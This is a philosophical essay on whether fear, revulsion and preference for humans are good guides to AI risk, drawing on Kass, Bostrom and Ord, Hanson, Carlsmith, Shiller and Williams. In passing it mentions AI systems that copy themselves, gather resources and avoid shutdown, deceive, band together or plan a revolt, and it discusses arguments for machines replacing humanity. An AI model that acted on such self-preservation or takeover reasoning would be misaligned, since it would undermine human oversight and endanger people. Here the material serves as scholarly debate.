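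Still, the law had sounded very plausible. It was funny, it flattered sceptics, and a few well-known futurists seemed to fit it perfectly. Many claims that people's p(doom) comes from maleness, religion or greed are plausible in the same way, but their supporters haven't checked them against a collection of cases.

### What the two sides disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, investigated the disagreement more directly through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and their colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. The participants read each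 other's arguments, discussed them and revised their forecasts over about two months in 2023.

| Group | Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The two groups began about 250-fold apart and ended about 170-fold apart. The researchers found moderate evidence that the participants had engaged with each other and understood the other side's arguments. These results count against the view that sceptics would become alarmed if they could bear to look at the arguments, and the view that worried people would calm down if they left their own circle for a while.

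The groups' disagreement was not mainly about the next few years. The researchers looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer. The best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. When the researchers asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and lesser disasters, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. People who can't face the thought of an AI catastrophe would be unlikely to give it a 30% chance. The sceptics seem to have thought that the dangerous changes would come slowly, and perhaps that people would have time to respond.

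Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the remaining disagreement came partly from different views of how the world works. Each group put the burden of proof on the other. The sceptics gave great weight to how slowly societies usually change and how rarely predictions of catastrophe come true. The concerned participants thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

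The study had 22 participants, not chosen at random, so it can't show what divides the public or the industry. It also doesn't rule out emotional explanations altogether. Where a person puts the burden of proof is an unargued starting point, so psychology might influence it. A fearful person may find it natural to demand proof of safety, and a cheerful person to demand proof of danger. To test this, the researchers would have had to measure participants' dread before the participants read anything and compare it with the side they took.

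## Whether fear and revulsion can count as evidence

Someone may demand proof that AI is safe simply because she is afraid of it. If fear only disturbs her thinking, she should try to set it aside. But many philosophers think fear is often a reason to believe something is dangerous, much as seeing a car is a reason to believe a car is there. If they are right, fear and revulsion count as evidence about AI, and we have to ask what they are evidence of.

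### Fear as a kind of perception

Christine Tappolet holds a perceptual theory of emotion, according to which fear is a way of perceiving something as fearsome, as sight is a way of perceiving a banana as yellow. In *Emotion and Perception* (2016), she describes a huge dog leaping towards a walker on a lonely mountain lane. The walker's heart pounds, she can't take her eyes off the dog, and she wants to run. Like sight, fear usually feels a certain way and arises in response to things around us. We can't start or stop it at will, and it can be correct or mistaken. The walker doesn't have to form a judgement, or even have a concept of danger, to be afraid, which is why babies and animals can be afraid too.

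*The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* lists Tappolet and Sabine Döring among the philosophers who compare emotion to perception to explain how emotions can justify beliefs. On this view, being afraid of a dog is a reason to believe that it is dangerous, just as hearing a B-flat is a reason to believe that someone is playing one. Both reasons are *defeasible*, meaning that other information can override them. Fear counts for less if the person panics at every dog, as does the sound if the listener has damaged hearing.

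The walker can see the dog, whereas someone who dreads superintelligent machines has only read about or imagined them. People can frighten themselves by imagining almost anything, so even on the perceptual theory, her dread is a much weaker reason than the walker's fear.

### Brady's reply

Michael Brady thinks the theory gives fear too much credit as a reason and too little for prompting people to look for reasons. In *Emotional Insight* (2016), a summary of his book, he compares seeing a car in the outside lane with fearing a bull in a farmer's field. A driver who sees the car doesn't normally look for further reasons to believe it is there. Someone who is afraid of the bull keeps her attention on it and tries to find out whether it is dangerous. Brady concludes that her fear prompts this search but is never a sufficient reason by itself. He thinks the prompting is valuable because looking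 may help her understand why the bull is dangerous, and she might not have looked without the fear.

In *Emotional Insight*, a review of the book, Monteleone explains that this still lets fear stand in for reasons that a person hasn't found yet. A man who is afraid of a lion may treat his fear as evidence that the lion is dangerous. Once he has noticed its claws and teeth, his fear gives him no further reason to think so.

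Treating fear as evidence can lead to double counting. Suppose a woman works through the premises about ability, aims and power and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, which frightens her. If she then raises her estimate to 15% because she is frightened, she has counted the same arguments twice.

Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, defends the perceptual theory by distinguishing the reasons there are from the reasons a person possesses. A lion's claws are a reason to think it dangerous even if nobody has noticed them. A man who hasn't noticed them doesn't possess that reason, but on Vahid's view his fear can itself give him a reason to think the lion dangerous. Mueller (2021) describes a rival view on which we feel emotions in response to values we have already noticed. On this view, just as someone who expects rain because the sky is grey must first have seen the grey sky,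 someone who is afraid must already have some awareness of the danger, so fear can't be what first reveals it.

These philosophers could all advise a frightened reader to examine the arguments about AI, but they disagree about what she may believe before she has done so, or if she never can. Brady admits that her search may be biased, because people tend to look for reasons that confirm what they already feel. He thinks she needs good habits of attention to counteract this. Monteleone doubts that emotions always lead people to look for the truth. A dangerous driver who gets angry when someone honks at him is probably trying to shift the blame. An expert humiliated by a machine might search its work for mistakes for a similar reason, and a campaigner might read only the reports that justify her alarm.

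### Fear that persists against one's judgement

Many people are afraid of spiders they know are harmless. Philosophers call such an emotion *recalcitrant* because it conflicts with the person's own judgement. *The Cognitive Impenetrability of Recalcitrant Emotions* gives the example of a person who keeps thinking "I know this is safe" but still feels afraid.

These cases are a problem for the view that fear is a judgement, since the person would then believe both that the spider is dangerous and that it isn't. The perceptual theory accounts for them better. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after we have measured them. Döring calls the clash between emotion and judgement a "conflict without contradiction". Laasik writes in *Recalcitrant Emotions* that Döring regards this conflict as rational and not merely psychological. Laasik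 suggests that it arises between different strands of evidence.

However, we call it irrational to fear a harmless spider, but not to see the lines as unequal. Brady can explain the difference by saying that the frightened person is wasting her attention on a question she has already answered. Tappolet replies that emotions are more plastic than eyesight. People can get over a fear of spiders, but they can't learn to see the lines as equal, so it makes sense to expect them to work on the fear. Majeed, in *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, doubts that we should use the irrationality of these cases to choose a theory of emotion, partly because the term covers at least two different phenomena.

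A man who has studied the arguments about AI may think the risk is negligible and still lie awake worrying about it. On the perceptual theory, AI still seems dangerous to him, but he has grounds to discount this, as he would with the two lines. On Brady's account, his fear keeps prompting him to look for more evidence, but he has reason to look only if he might have missed something. Neither account guarantees that his judgement is correct, since he may have made a mistake in his reasoning, and his fear may then be warranted.

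The opposite conflict also occurs, as when Carlsmith took the arguments about AI seriously but felt no fear. He could not infer from his lack of fear that AI was safe, just as the man lying awake cannot infer from his fear that it is dangerous.

### Fitting emotions and the moralistic fallacy

An emotion is *fitting* when it represents its object correctly. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and envy is fitting when a rival has something good that one lacks. Strength matters too, so terror at a tiny risk is not fitting, though mild concern might be.

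In a paper published in 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is morally right to feel it. Yao calls the paper canonical and describes the mistake it identified, the *moralistic fallacy*, as inferring that an emotion is accurate directly from its moral propriety, or inaccurate directly from its impropriety. Envying a friend's success may be mean, but her success can still be enviable. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of the pair's later book, gives the example of a racist joke that is funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused by it. It also notes that virtuous people won't fear everything that is fearsome. A brave firefighter may walk calmly into a burning house even though it is dangerous.

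It is equally mistaken to call an emotion unfitting because it is unpleasant or does no good. People make this mistake about AI when they dismiss fear of it as paralysing. Fear can be paralysing, as it was for the student who tried to believe in the danger on a gut level. That was a good reason to stop trying, but it was not evidence about what machines will do. Other people admire calm and find alarm undignified. A passenger who keeps playing cards on a sinking ship may be more dignified than one who screams, but both are in the same danger.

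Campaigners can make the same mistake in the other direction. If frightened people are more likely to support regulation, a campaigner who wants regulation has a reason to frighten them, but that doesn't make their fear fitting.

Fear can also be fitting when nothing bad happens. Someone forced to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is right to be terrified, even if the chamber is empty. Similarly, if there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, great fear is fitting even if everybody survives. If the chance is one in a billion, the same fear is far too strong. We therefore have to know roughly how dangerous AI is before we can say whether the fear is fitting.

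Other emotions about AI depend less on forecasts. Promethean shame, which people feel because they were born rather than made, is fitting only if being born is a defect. A person could be certain that machines will surpass her at everything and still deny that this is shameful, just as hardly anyone is ashamed that cranes can lift more than people.

### Kass on the wisdom of repugnance

We can learn whether dogs are dangerous by seeing whether they bite, but it is much less clear how to learn whether something is repugnant. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), the bioethicist Leon Kass nevertheless argues that revulsion can be a guide to what is wrong. The essay, written after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, calls for a ban on cloning humans. In *Preventing a Brave New World*, which he later submitted to Congress as testimony, Kass said that a ban would also give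 people some control over technologies that threaten to bring about a "post-human" future.

Kass admits that "revulsion is not an argument". But he asks whether anyone can fully justify our horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, at mutilating a corpse or at eating human flesh. He thinks we can't, and that this doesn't make our horror suspect. In such cases, he says, repugnance expresses a wisdom we can't fully put into words. He believes human cloning is another such case. He therefore treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence that something is wrong, and places the burden of argument on those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition.

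This view has some merit, because moral reasoning has to start somewhere. A person who gave up every conviction she couldn't derive from another would have none left. Kass also offers reasons for the revulsion. He thinks a cloned child would struggle to form its own identity, having children would become more like manufacturing them, and parents would have despotic control over them. In a later interview, The Aquila Report's *The Meaning of the Gosnell Trial*, he calls repugnance "some kind of wake-up call" that something needs attention. This is close to Brady's view of fear.

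Kass's list of horrors also includes rape and murder, but these examples don't help his case much, because the harm to the victim is an excellent argument against both. His case depends on examples like the corpse, where it is hard to say who is harmed.

Critics usually reply that people have felt revulsion at many things that were not wrong. Many white Americans were once revolted by marriages between black and white people, and their disgust was probably as immediate and sincere as anyone's disgust at cloning. In vitro fertilisation, in which doctors combine egg and sperm in a laboratory, is an example closer to Kass's subject. According to *Leon Kass, The Wisdom of Repugnance (1997)*, a set of course notes on the essay, assisted reproduction accounts for over 50,000 births a year in the United States, more than 1% of the total.

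Kass acknowledges that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, but he adds that this is not always for the better. He quotes a Dostoevsky character: "man gets used to everything—the beast!" Kass is right that growing used to something doesn't make it acceptable, since people also grew used to slavery. But his view then fits any outcome, because he can call the revulsion wise if it lasts and say that people have become coarse if it fades. He also insists that cloning repels us because it violates things we rightly hold dear, not because it is new. But a person can't tell from the feeling alone which of these causes her disgust.

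We can try to find out what someone is reacting to by changing one feature of the case at a time. Suppose a man is revolted by the idea of machines that look like people living on after humanity dies out. If he imagines the same machines as plain metal boxes and feels fine, he was probably reacting to their faces, like the participants who thought androids more damaging than mechanical robots. If he is still revolted, he can ask what else bothers him. He may find that he can't bear the thought of a world without children, which is a reason he can explain and defend to other people.

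### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggest a more systematic way to check whether people oppose a change only because it is a change. *Status quo bias* means inappropriately preferring an option because it keeps things as they are. In one study they cite, Californian electricity customers, some of whom already had much more reliable service than others, chose between six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of those with unreliable service preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of each group chose what the other group had.

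Bostrom and Ord apply their test to drugs or genetic changes that would make people more intelligent. It works in the same way for a posthumanist proposal, such as a safe and cheap brain implant that would let everyone remember 20% more. Suppose a critic thinks that the implant would make the world worse because people would brood over old quarrels. The test then has four steps:

1. Identify the quantity that would change. Here it is how much people can remember, which we can call *m*.
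2. Ask whether an increase would be bad overall. The critic says that it would.
3. Ask whether a decrease would be bad overall. If everyone remembered 20% less, they would forget many quarrels, but also their friends' birthdays and much of what they had learned. The critic says that this would be bad too.
4. Ask why the present amount should be better than both.

If *V* stands for how good the overall consequences are, the critic believes that

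V(m + 20%) < V(m) and V(m − 20%) < V(m)

The present amount of human memory is then a *local optimum*, better than the amounts on either side. Our memory could have been much better or worse, and only a few of the possible amounts can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if we happened to have one of them. The critic therefore needs to explain why we do, and if she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

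Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations that an opponent of improving memory might give. She could say that evolution has already found the best value. That is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but our ancestors didn't need to pass exams, and evolution favours reproduction over happiness. She could point to the cost of the transition, which may be why the United States has not adopted the metric system. But schools would have to adapt to better memories only once, and the benefits would last. She could appeal to unforeseen risks, though there could also be unforeseen benefits. Or she could say that we should benefit people who will exist anyway, and have no duty to create better-off people or turn ourselves into different people. This has some force against a radical transformation, but little against a slightly better memory.

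In a second version, the *double reversal test*, a natural threat lowers the quantity first. Suppose pollution is about to damage everyone's memory, and people get the implant to cancel out the damage. Years later, the pollution clears, and if they do nothing, they will remember more than people ever have. If the critic finds it absurd to poison the water to keep their memories as they were, she apparently agrees that better memories would be good, and she should have welcomed the implant without the pollution. This version allows for costs and risks, because she has already considered them in deciding that the poisoning would be a bad idea.

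Someone can refuse a change and still pass the test. Bostrom and Ord think that we could reasonably refuse to make everyone four inches taller, because we would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. Someone can also pass by wanting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to parents choosing their children's genes, and he seems to think that parents already control their children too much. He doesn't claim that the present level of control is ideal, so he doesn't have to explain why it would happen to be.

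Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less decisive about very large changes. It would be surprising if the best amount of memory were within a few per cent of what we have, but much less surprising if it were somewhere between ours and that of a machine that never forgets. So a person can consistently accept the implant and still refuse to let machines replace humanity. Replacement also isn't a quantity that we could reduce slightly.

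Gradual disempowerment fits the test better, because we can ask what share of important decisions machines should make. Suppose machines make a tenth of them, and a critic opposes raising this to a fifth. If she would prefer a twentieth, she passes for the same reason as Sandel. If she thinks a tenth is exactly right, she has to say why. She might answer that people could easily hand over more decisions later, but might not be able to take them back once they had forgotten how to make them. That would be a fairly good version of the argument from risk.

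The reversal test concerns only consequences, so it can't refute someone who thinks a change would be wrong however well it turned out. Kass thinks the question of whether cloning fulfils or perverts human procreation matters more than its benefits and harms. Even so, he answered a similar challenge when a friend asked whether he would defend asexual reproduction as natural if humans had always reproduced that way and someone had just invented sex. Kass replied that human life could never have arisen without sex, because the search for a partner gives animals a richer relationship to the world. This is disputable, but it is at least the kind of explanation the test requires.

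### What fear of obsolescence can support

Fear of obsolescence is weak evidence that machines will surpass us, because people would probably feel it whether or not they will. The fear can't come from experience, since nobody has lived among machines that do everything better than people. Turing's contemporaries already dreaded intellectual rivals around 1950, when computers could do very little. Today, a chatbot that writes well can make someone feel replaceable whether or not AI keeps improving. This is a reason to discount the fear as evidence, but not to discount any good arguments that machines will surpass us.

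A translator who has watched her customers switch to a machine may have better grounds for her fear, but her evidence is the loss of customers rather than the fear itself. A cheerful colleague who had lost as many would have just as much reason to expect the trend to continue.

The fear is better evidence of what people would lose. A mathematician who grieves at the thought of a machine proving every theorem first has no experience of such a machine, but she knows from decades of work what it is like to find a proof. Her grief can also prompt her to ask what she would miss. Perhaps she would be happy to have the machine explain its proofs, in which case she mostly values understanding, which she could keep. Or she may discover that she wants other people to need her, and she would lose that.

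She should be more careful in predicting how unhappy she would be. Bostrom and Ord mention evidence that people systematically overestimate how long their emotional reactions to future events will last. She might find after a year that she enjoyed mathematics as an amateur. Her grief also doesn't show whether it would be right to prefer humans to machines that cared about other things.

One could object that some people do have relevant experience. Engineers who have tested AI models for years may feel uneasy about a model because they have noticed signs of danger they can't yet describe. An experienced nurse may sense that a baby is ill before any test confirms it, and her colleagues would be foolish to ignore her.

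Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for his on the intuitive skill of experts. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they try to work out when each of them is right. They conclude that the quality of an intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that expertise in decision making emerges only under specifiable conditions.

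The nurse meets these conditions because she sees many babies and soon finds out which of them were ill. An engineer could meet them for current models if she often learns whether the ones that worried her had something wrong with them. To check, her company could ask her to record her unease about each model before anyone investigates it. Suppose that she does this for 200 models, with these results:

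| | Hidden problem | No hidden problem |
|---|---|---|
| She felt uneasy | 20 | 20 |
| She did not | 8 | 152 |

Only 28 of the 200 models (14%) had a hidden problem, but half of the models that made her uneasy had one. She felt uneasy about 71% of the faulty models and about 12% of the others, so her unease has a likelihood ratio of about 6. Her colleagues should investigate any similar model that worries her, even if she can't say why.

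Her record would be much weaker evidence about machines far more capable than any she has tested. Her unease about the aims of today's models is some evidence about the aims of their successors, but the successors may differ in ways she has had no chance to learn. If she has a strong feeling that a superintelligent machine would kill everyone, her colleagues should ask what she has seen that makes her think so.

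## Whether preferring humans to machine successors is a prejudice

The economist Robin Hanson accuses people of "othering" machines. He thinks they fear advanced AI mostly because it will be unlike them. If he is right, their fear is more like a dislike of foreigners than an engineer's unease about a faulty model, and it deserves about as little trust as that dislike does.

### Hanson's charge

In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson says that most people now disapprove of othering humans, or even animals, but that othering AIs is becoming respectable. He blames prejudice against metal minds and a fear of change, which is stronger because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

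Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people, including Grace and Yampolskiy. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, published on Overcoming Bias, he concludes that the best explanation of their differences is how partial each person feels to humans over AIs. More partial people tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive and good at banding together. They also give AIs' experiences less moral weight and think that some human core will keep our descendants recognisable. Hanson takes this pattern as evidence that partiality drives these opinions, since he would otherwise find it puzzling that they go together.

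A less damaging explanation is that distrust of AIs leads people to feel partial to humans. Someone who has studied how engineers train neural networks may conclude that machines will have alien aims. She will then expect them to deceive us, and will probably feel partial to humans as a result. Hanson concedes that causality can run in both directions, so we can't tell from his conversations whether the distrust or the partiality causes the other. His theory also fits poorly with the research on distinctiveness threat. He says that we fear others more the stranger they are, but people found lifelike androids more threatening than robots that looked like machines.

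Hanson says that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him less horrified than most people by unusual styles of thought, but that this doesn't obviously make him wrong. The people he accuses of othering could say the same about their partiality.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs the charge in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or overthrow governments, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless.
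2. In fact, AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things or to have such values.
3. The extra fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for our own group.

The argument depends on the second step, because without it the extra fear could be a sensible response to extra danger. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob who, unlike most people, likes to murder. If Bob gains a lot of power, parents are right to hold their babies close, because he differs from other people in a way that matters. Carlsmith also notes that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of conscious machines and don't mind that they are made of silicon. Prejudice against silicon minds therefore doesn't explain the fears of the people Hanson most wants to criticise.

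Hanson defends the second step partly by arguing that AIs will be more like us than people expect. Companies will design them to fit into jobs and social roles made for humans, and will test them for bad behaviour. He also doubts that kindness keeps humans peaceful. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property. In his view, they refrain mainly because the law would punish them, and because anyone who joins one such grab might be a victim of the next. He expects the same incentives to restrain AIs.

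A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might not either, and a machine planning a revolt would risk exposure each time it tried to recruit another.

Carlsmith thinks this part of Hanson's case needs more argument. A machine that fits into the human economy may still have values very unlike ours, much as a spy can be an excellent secretary. The law may not restrain machines with more physical power than the police. The example of the retired people also leaves out that most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human.

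Hanson's other defence is that future humans will be stranger than people expect. He believes that human values have changed enormously through history, that reasoning played only a modest part in this, and that the changes will speed up even without AI. If our great-great-grandchildren would appal us anyway, it seems odd to fear only machine successors.

Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously, though he suspects that Hanson exaggerates how far human values would drift. He also shows that the argument can support a conclusion Hanson doesn't want. If future humans would by default create a world we consider worthless, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over future humans, rather than less control over AIs.

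Carlsmith argues that our being glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us proves little, because almost any beings would be glad that nobody had prevented them from having their values, even beings who wanted to maximise suffering. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery. If he would come to agree with us after hearing why slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason did much to change human values. On his account, Aristotle might understand everything about our world and still be horrified, and in that case it is unclear why he should have welcomed us.

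### The danger of seeking control

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Hanson has noticed something important. He is uneasy about anyone trying to decide what later beings will value, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should be too. People have often mistaken groups that were merely different for groups that wanted to kill them, and a civilisation that tries to control everything it distrusts can do terrible things.

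Carlsmith rejects some of Hanson's language, such as the claim that worried people want to "brainwash" their descendants. In Carlsmith's example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paper clips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. She hasn't brainwashed Sally, because Sally never existed. But he admits in a footnote that companies train AI by repeatedly altering a system that already exists, so the worry about brainwashing is much more serious for them than for the person who diverts the boulder.

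Hanson also warns that if people enslave AIs capable of resenting it, the AIs may revolt. He thinks it would cost little to leave them free, because AIs are so easy to copy that competition would keep their wages close to what they need to survive. Refusing them freedom out of fear could then bring about the disaster people feared. Someone can accept this claim about probability without caring about the interests of machines.

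### Whether machines would be our descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson offers an evolutionary argument against the fear of AI. He says evolution gave us a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside us. But future AIs are "literally our descendants", he argues, and natural selection does not favour creatures that fight their own descendants for being strange. He uses "genes" for anything that codes for behaviour, and says that most human genes are now in culture. Since we are training AIs to share our laughter, love, art and law, he thinks they will pass on our genes in this sense.

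Hanson compares machines to people who settle in space. He thinks it would be a mistake to keep everybody on Earth in case the settlers one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. His reasons are that no space people exist yet, and that those who will exist are our children as much as anyone else is.

On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) accuses Hanson of a basic confusion in this passage. He certainly uses the word "genes" very loosely. Culture and DNA spread by different routes, and the spread of one can hinder the other. A monastery may pass on its customs for a thousand years although none of the monks has children. A man who wants grandchildren would not be satisfied to learn that a machine will tell his jokes. Natural selection is also a strange guide to what we should want. A doctor who secretly fathers hundreds of children by his patients has spread his genes very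 successfully, but we don't admire him for it.

The comparison with space also assumes that machine successors would feel and care about things, which is in dispute. We know that space settlers would, because they would be people. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggests that Hanson and his opponents disagree because he pictures AIs with unfamiliar values and they picture systems with no values at all. The commenter asks whether a future with no humans, in which automated factories build self-driving cars, would be good or something to mourn.

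### Shiller's case for replacement

In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that we should eventually let machine descendants have the planet. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity to love. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, disease and ageing.

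Shiller starts from a principle that many people accept: we should not gain small benefits for ourselves by making future generations much worse off. For example, it is wrong to profit from polluting the atmosphere, even though different people will be born as a result, and each of them may owe their existence to our choice. He argues that it is hard to accept this principle without also accepting that we should make future generations much better off if we can do so by giving up comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist.

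Shiller says that human lives are far from the best possible. The principle implies that once we can design creatures that have much better lives and use the Earth's resources more efficiently than we do, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them. Nobody would have to die early, since each generation could be much smaller than the last. Shiller calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for our species to do and hopes that we will have "the grace to step out of the way", but he doesn't say that anyone should stop people from having children.

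Suppose that an average human life has a value of 6, an artificial life has a value of 9, and the resources for one human could support ten artificial creatures. Replacing the human would then raise the total value from 6 to 90. Ten creatures whose lives were no better than ours would already raise it to 60, so most of the gain comes from supporting more lives with the same resources. Someone who thinks that we have no reason to create extra happy beings will count only the improvement from 6 to 9.

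Shiller replies to several objections. One is that human imperfections may make our lives richer. He answers that it would be remarkable if we had lucked into exactly the right amount of misery, which is close to the reasoning behind the reversal test, and that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them. Another is that we might be able to perfect humans instead. He thinks starting from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that evolution didn't design for repair. A third is that humans may add to the variety of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a few small human communities.

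The objection about consciousness is harder to answer. Shiller assumes that machines can be conscious, but he calls it "very reasonable" to think that we might never know whether we had created artificial minds. If we were wrong, we would have replaced ourselves with nobody. With the invented figures above, and a value of zero for machines that feel nothing, the calculation recommends replacement whenever

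p × 90 > 6

where p is the probability that the machines are conscious. The gamble is worthwhile as soon as p exceeds about 7%. Many people will find it absurd to give up humanity for a 7% chance that its successors feel anything, especially since they could wait and learn more. A supporter of Shiller's can accept that point and still favour replacement later on, once the evidence is better.

He also assumes that we will be able to choose the machines' traits, which people who fear an AI catastrophe doubt. His argument therefore gives no reason to welcome whatever machines a race between companies produces, and it counts against being replaced by Bostrom's paper-clip maker, because that future would contain no well-being.

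Some successionists argue that replacement is inevitable. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton made this case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. He reasoned that no single authority governs the world, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will eventually gain power. He thinks we can choose to be proud of the machines, as if they were our children, or to be horrified by them. But even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't determine which attitude is right, just as the inevitability of death doesn't require us to be pleased about it.

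### Williams on loyalty to humanity

Shiller compares our attachment to our own species with bias in favour of our own sex or race. The philosopher Peter Singer made this comparison famous. *Science and Speciesism* quotes his definition of speciesism as "a prejudice or attitude of bias" towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". According to the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said his opponents were trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

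Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends Williams's argument. If someone asks why humans matter more than ants, we may mention language or culture. But it is hard to say why these are better than the remarkable abilities of insects, except that we value them more. Williams thought that nothing is more important than anything else independently of a point of view. Human beings matter more *to us*, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

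Singer and others think we should care about sentience or rationality instead of species. Williams asked why those properties should count. If they count because we care about them, then being human can count for the same reason. If they are supposed to be better from no one's point of view in particular, somebody has to explain what that means. So loyalty to humanity doesn't need endorsement from a neutral standpoint, since his critics can't get that endorsement for their own values either.

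The critics deny that they need a point of view outside the human one. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* points out that people can also judge from the human point of view that humans are no more important than other creatures. The philosopher Julian Savulescu thinks that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Grau answers that if such reasons exist, one of them could be a reason for humans to care about humanity.

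Williams illustrated his view with a story about aliens who are wiser and better than we are, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices, or without us. He suspected that people who care only about sentience and rationality might collaborate with them. Others could resist out of loyalty to their own kind, much as a people might resist a conqueror who wanted to absorb its culture. We can reply to Shiller in the same way, since a person can agree that his machines would have better lives than ours and still refuse to make way for them.

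Savulescu also thinks that we could resist aliens who tried to kill us, because self-interest can justify self-defense. That justification doesn't apply to a peaceful handover to machines, in which nobody is killed. The only people with a complaint would be those who want humanity to continue after them, and self-interest in the ordinary sense doesn't explain why they should want that.

### Which loyalties are acceptable

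A racist could use Williams's defence, saying that his race matters more to him and that he needs no approval from the universe. Williams knew that loyalty to a group often comes with lies and violence, but he thought that racism and a preference for humans usually work differently. Racists tend to justify themselves with false claims, for example about intelligence, and these turn out to be excuses. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claim.

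Savulescu objects that a racist could drop the false claims and just say that he prefers his own race. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might, and notes that Williams himself didn't think this difference proved that humanism is not a prejudice. The reply is fair, but the racist could still defend himself this way, because Williams shows that loyalty to a group can be a reason without neutral support but not which groups deserve that loyalty.

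One way to distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism is by the acts each is used to justify. A mother may feed her own children before her neighbour's, but she may not poison her neighbour's children to improve her own children's chances. By this standard, loyalty to humanity could justify refusing to build successors, or keeping enough land for our grandchildren, but not tormenting conscious machines for our amusement. Most of what racists have done would be wrong by the same standard, though not every private preference for one's own group would be.

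Williams also distinguished racism from our treatment of other animals by pointing out that oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will, so the only question about animals is how we should treat them. This distinction may work for animals, but it doesn't help much with machines, because a machine might argue for its own rights more eloquently than any human could. Its arguments wouldn't prove that it was conscious, since a system that has learned from human writing could produce them without feeling anything. But ignoring them completely would be more like racism than like the way we treat animals.

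It is also unclear whom loyalty to humanity covers. Savulescu asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks this shows only that the biological definition of a human being doesn't matter. In everyday speech, a human being is one of us, and the silicon people plainly would be. But if the everyday idea can include them, it might also come to include machines that have lived among us for generations. Williams's defence would then support preferring some machine successors to others, and a person loyal to humanity in this sense might be content to be replaced by machines that count as one of us.

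### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes two thought experiments behind Samuel Scheffler's view that much of what we do now would lose its point if nobody came after us. In one, you will live a long, normal life, but you know that an asteroid will kill everyone thirty days after your death. In the other, everyone has become infertile, so no more people will be born, though nobody will die early.

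Scheffler expects that most of us would despair in both cases. A cancer researcher might stop looking for a cure if nobody would be left to need it. In the infertility case, nobody we love dies any sooner, so if we still despair, we must care about people we will never meet.

This could undermine Shiller's argument, which applies only if we would lose comparatively little by the change. If the last generations of humans would find their lives empty, the loss would be enormous. Shiller anticipates the worry about despair and answers that the last humans would have each other and their artificial children for company. Whether he is right depends on whether machine heirs can give people's lives meaning in the way Scheffler thinks later generations do.

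Danaher argues that artificial offspring could be our heirs. If everyone became infertile, even people who had never planned to have children would despair about the end of humanity, so he infers that a genetic connection is not what matters. He thinks we need heirs who share our values and carry on our projects, such as science, art and the relief of suffering. Artificial offspring could do this, perhaps better than biological children, because they would be less vulnerable to disease. He doesn't claim that we have a duty to create them, and he allows that we could also continue to have children.

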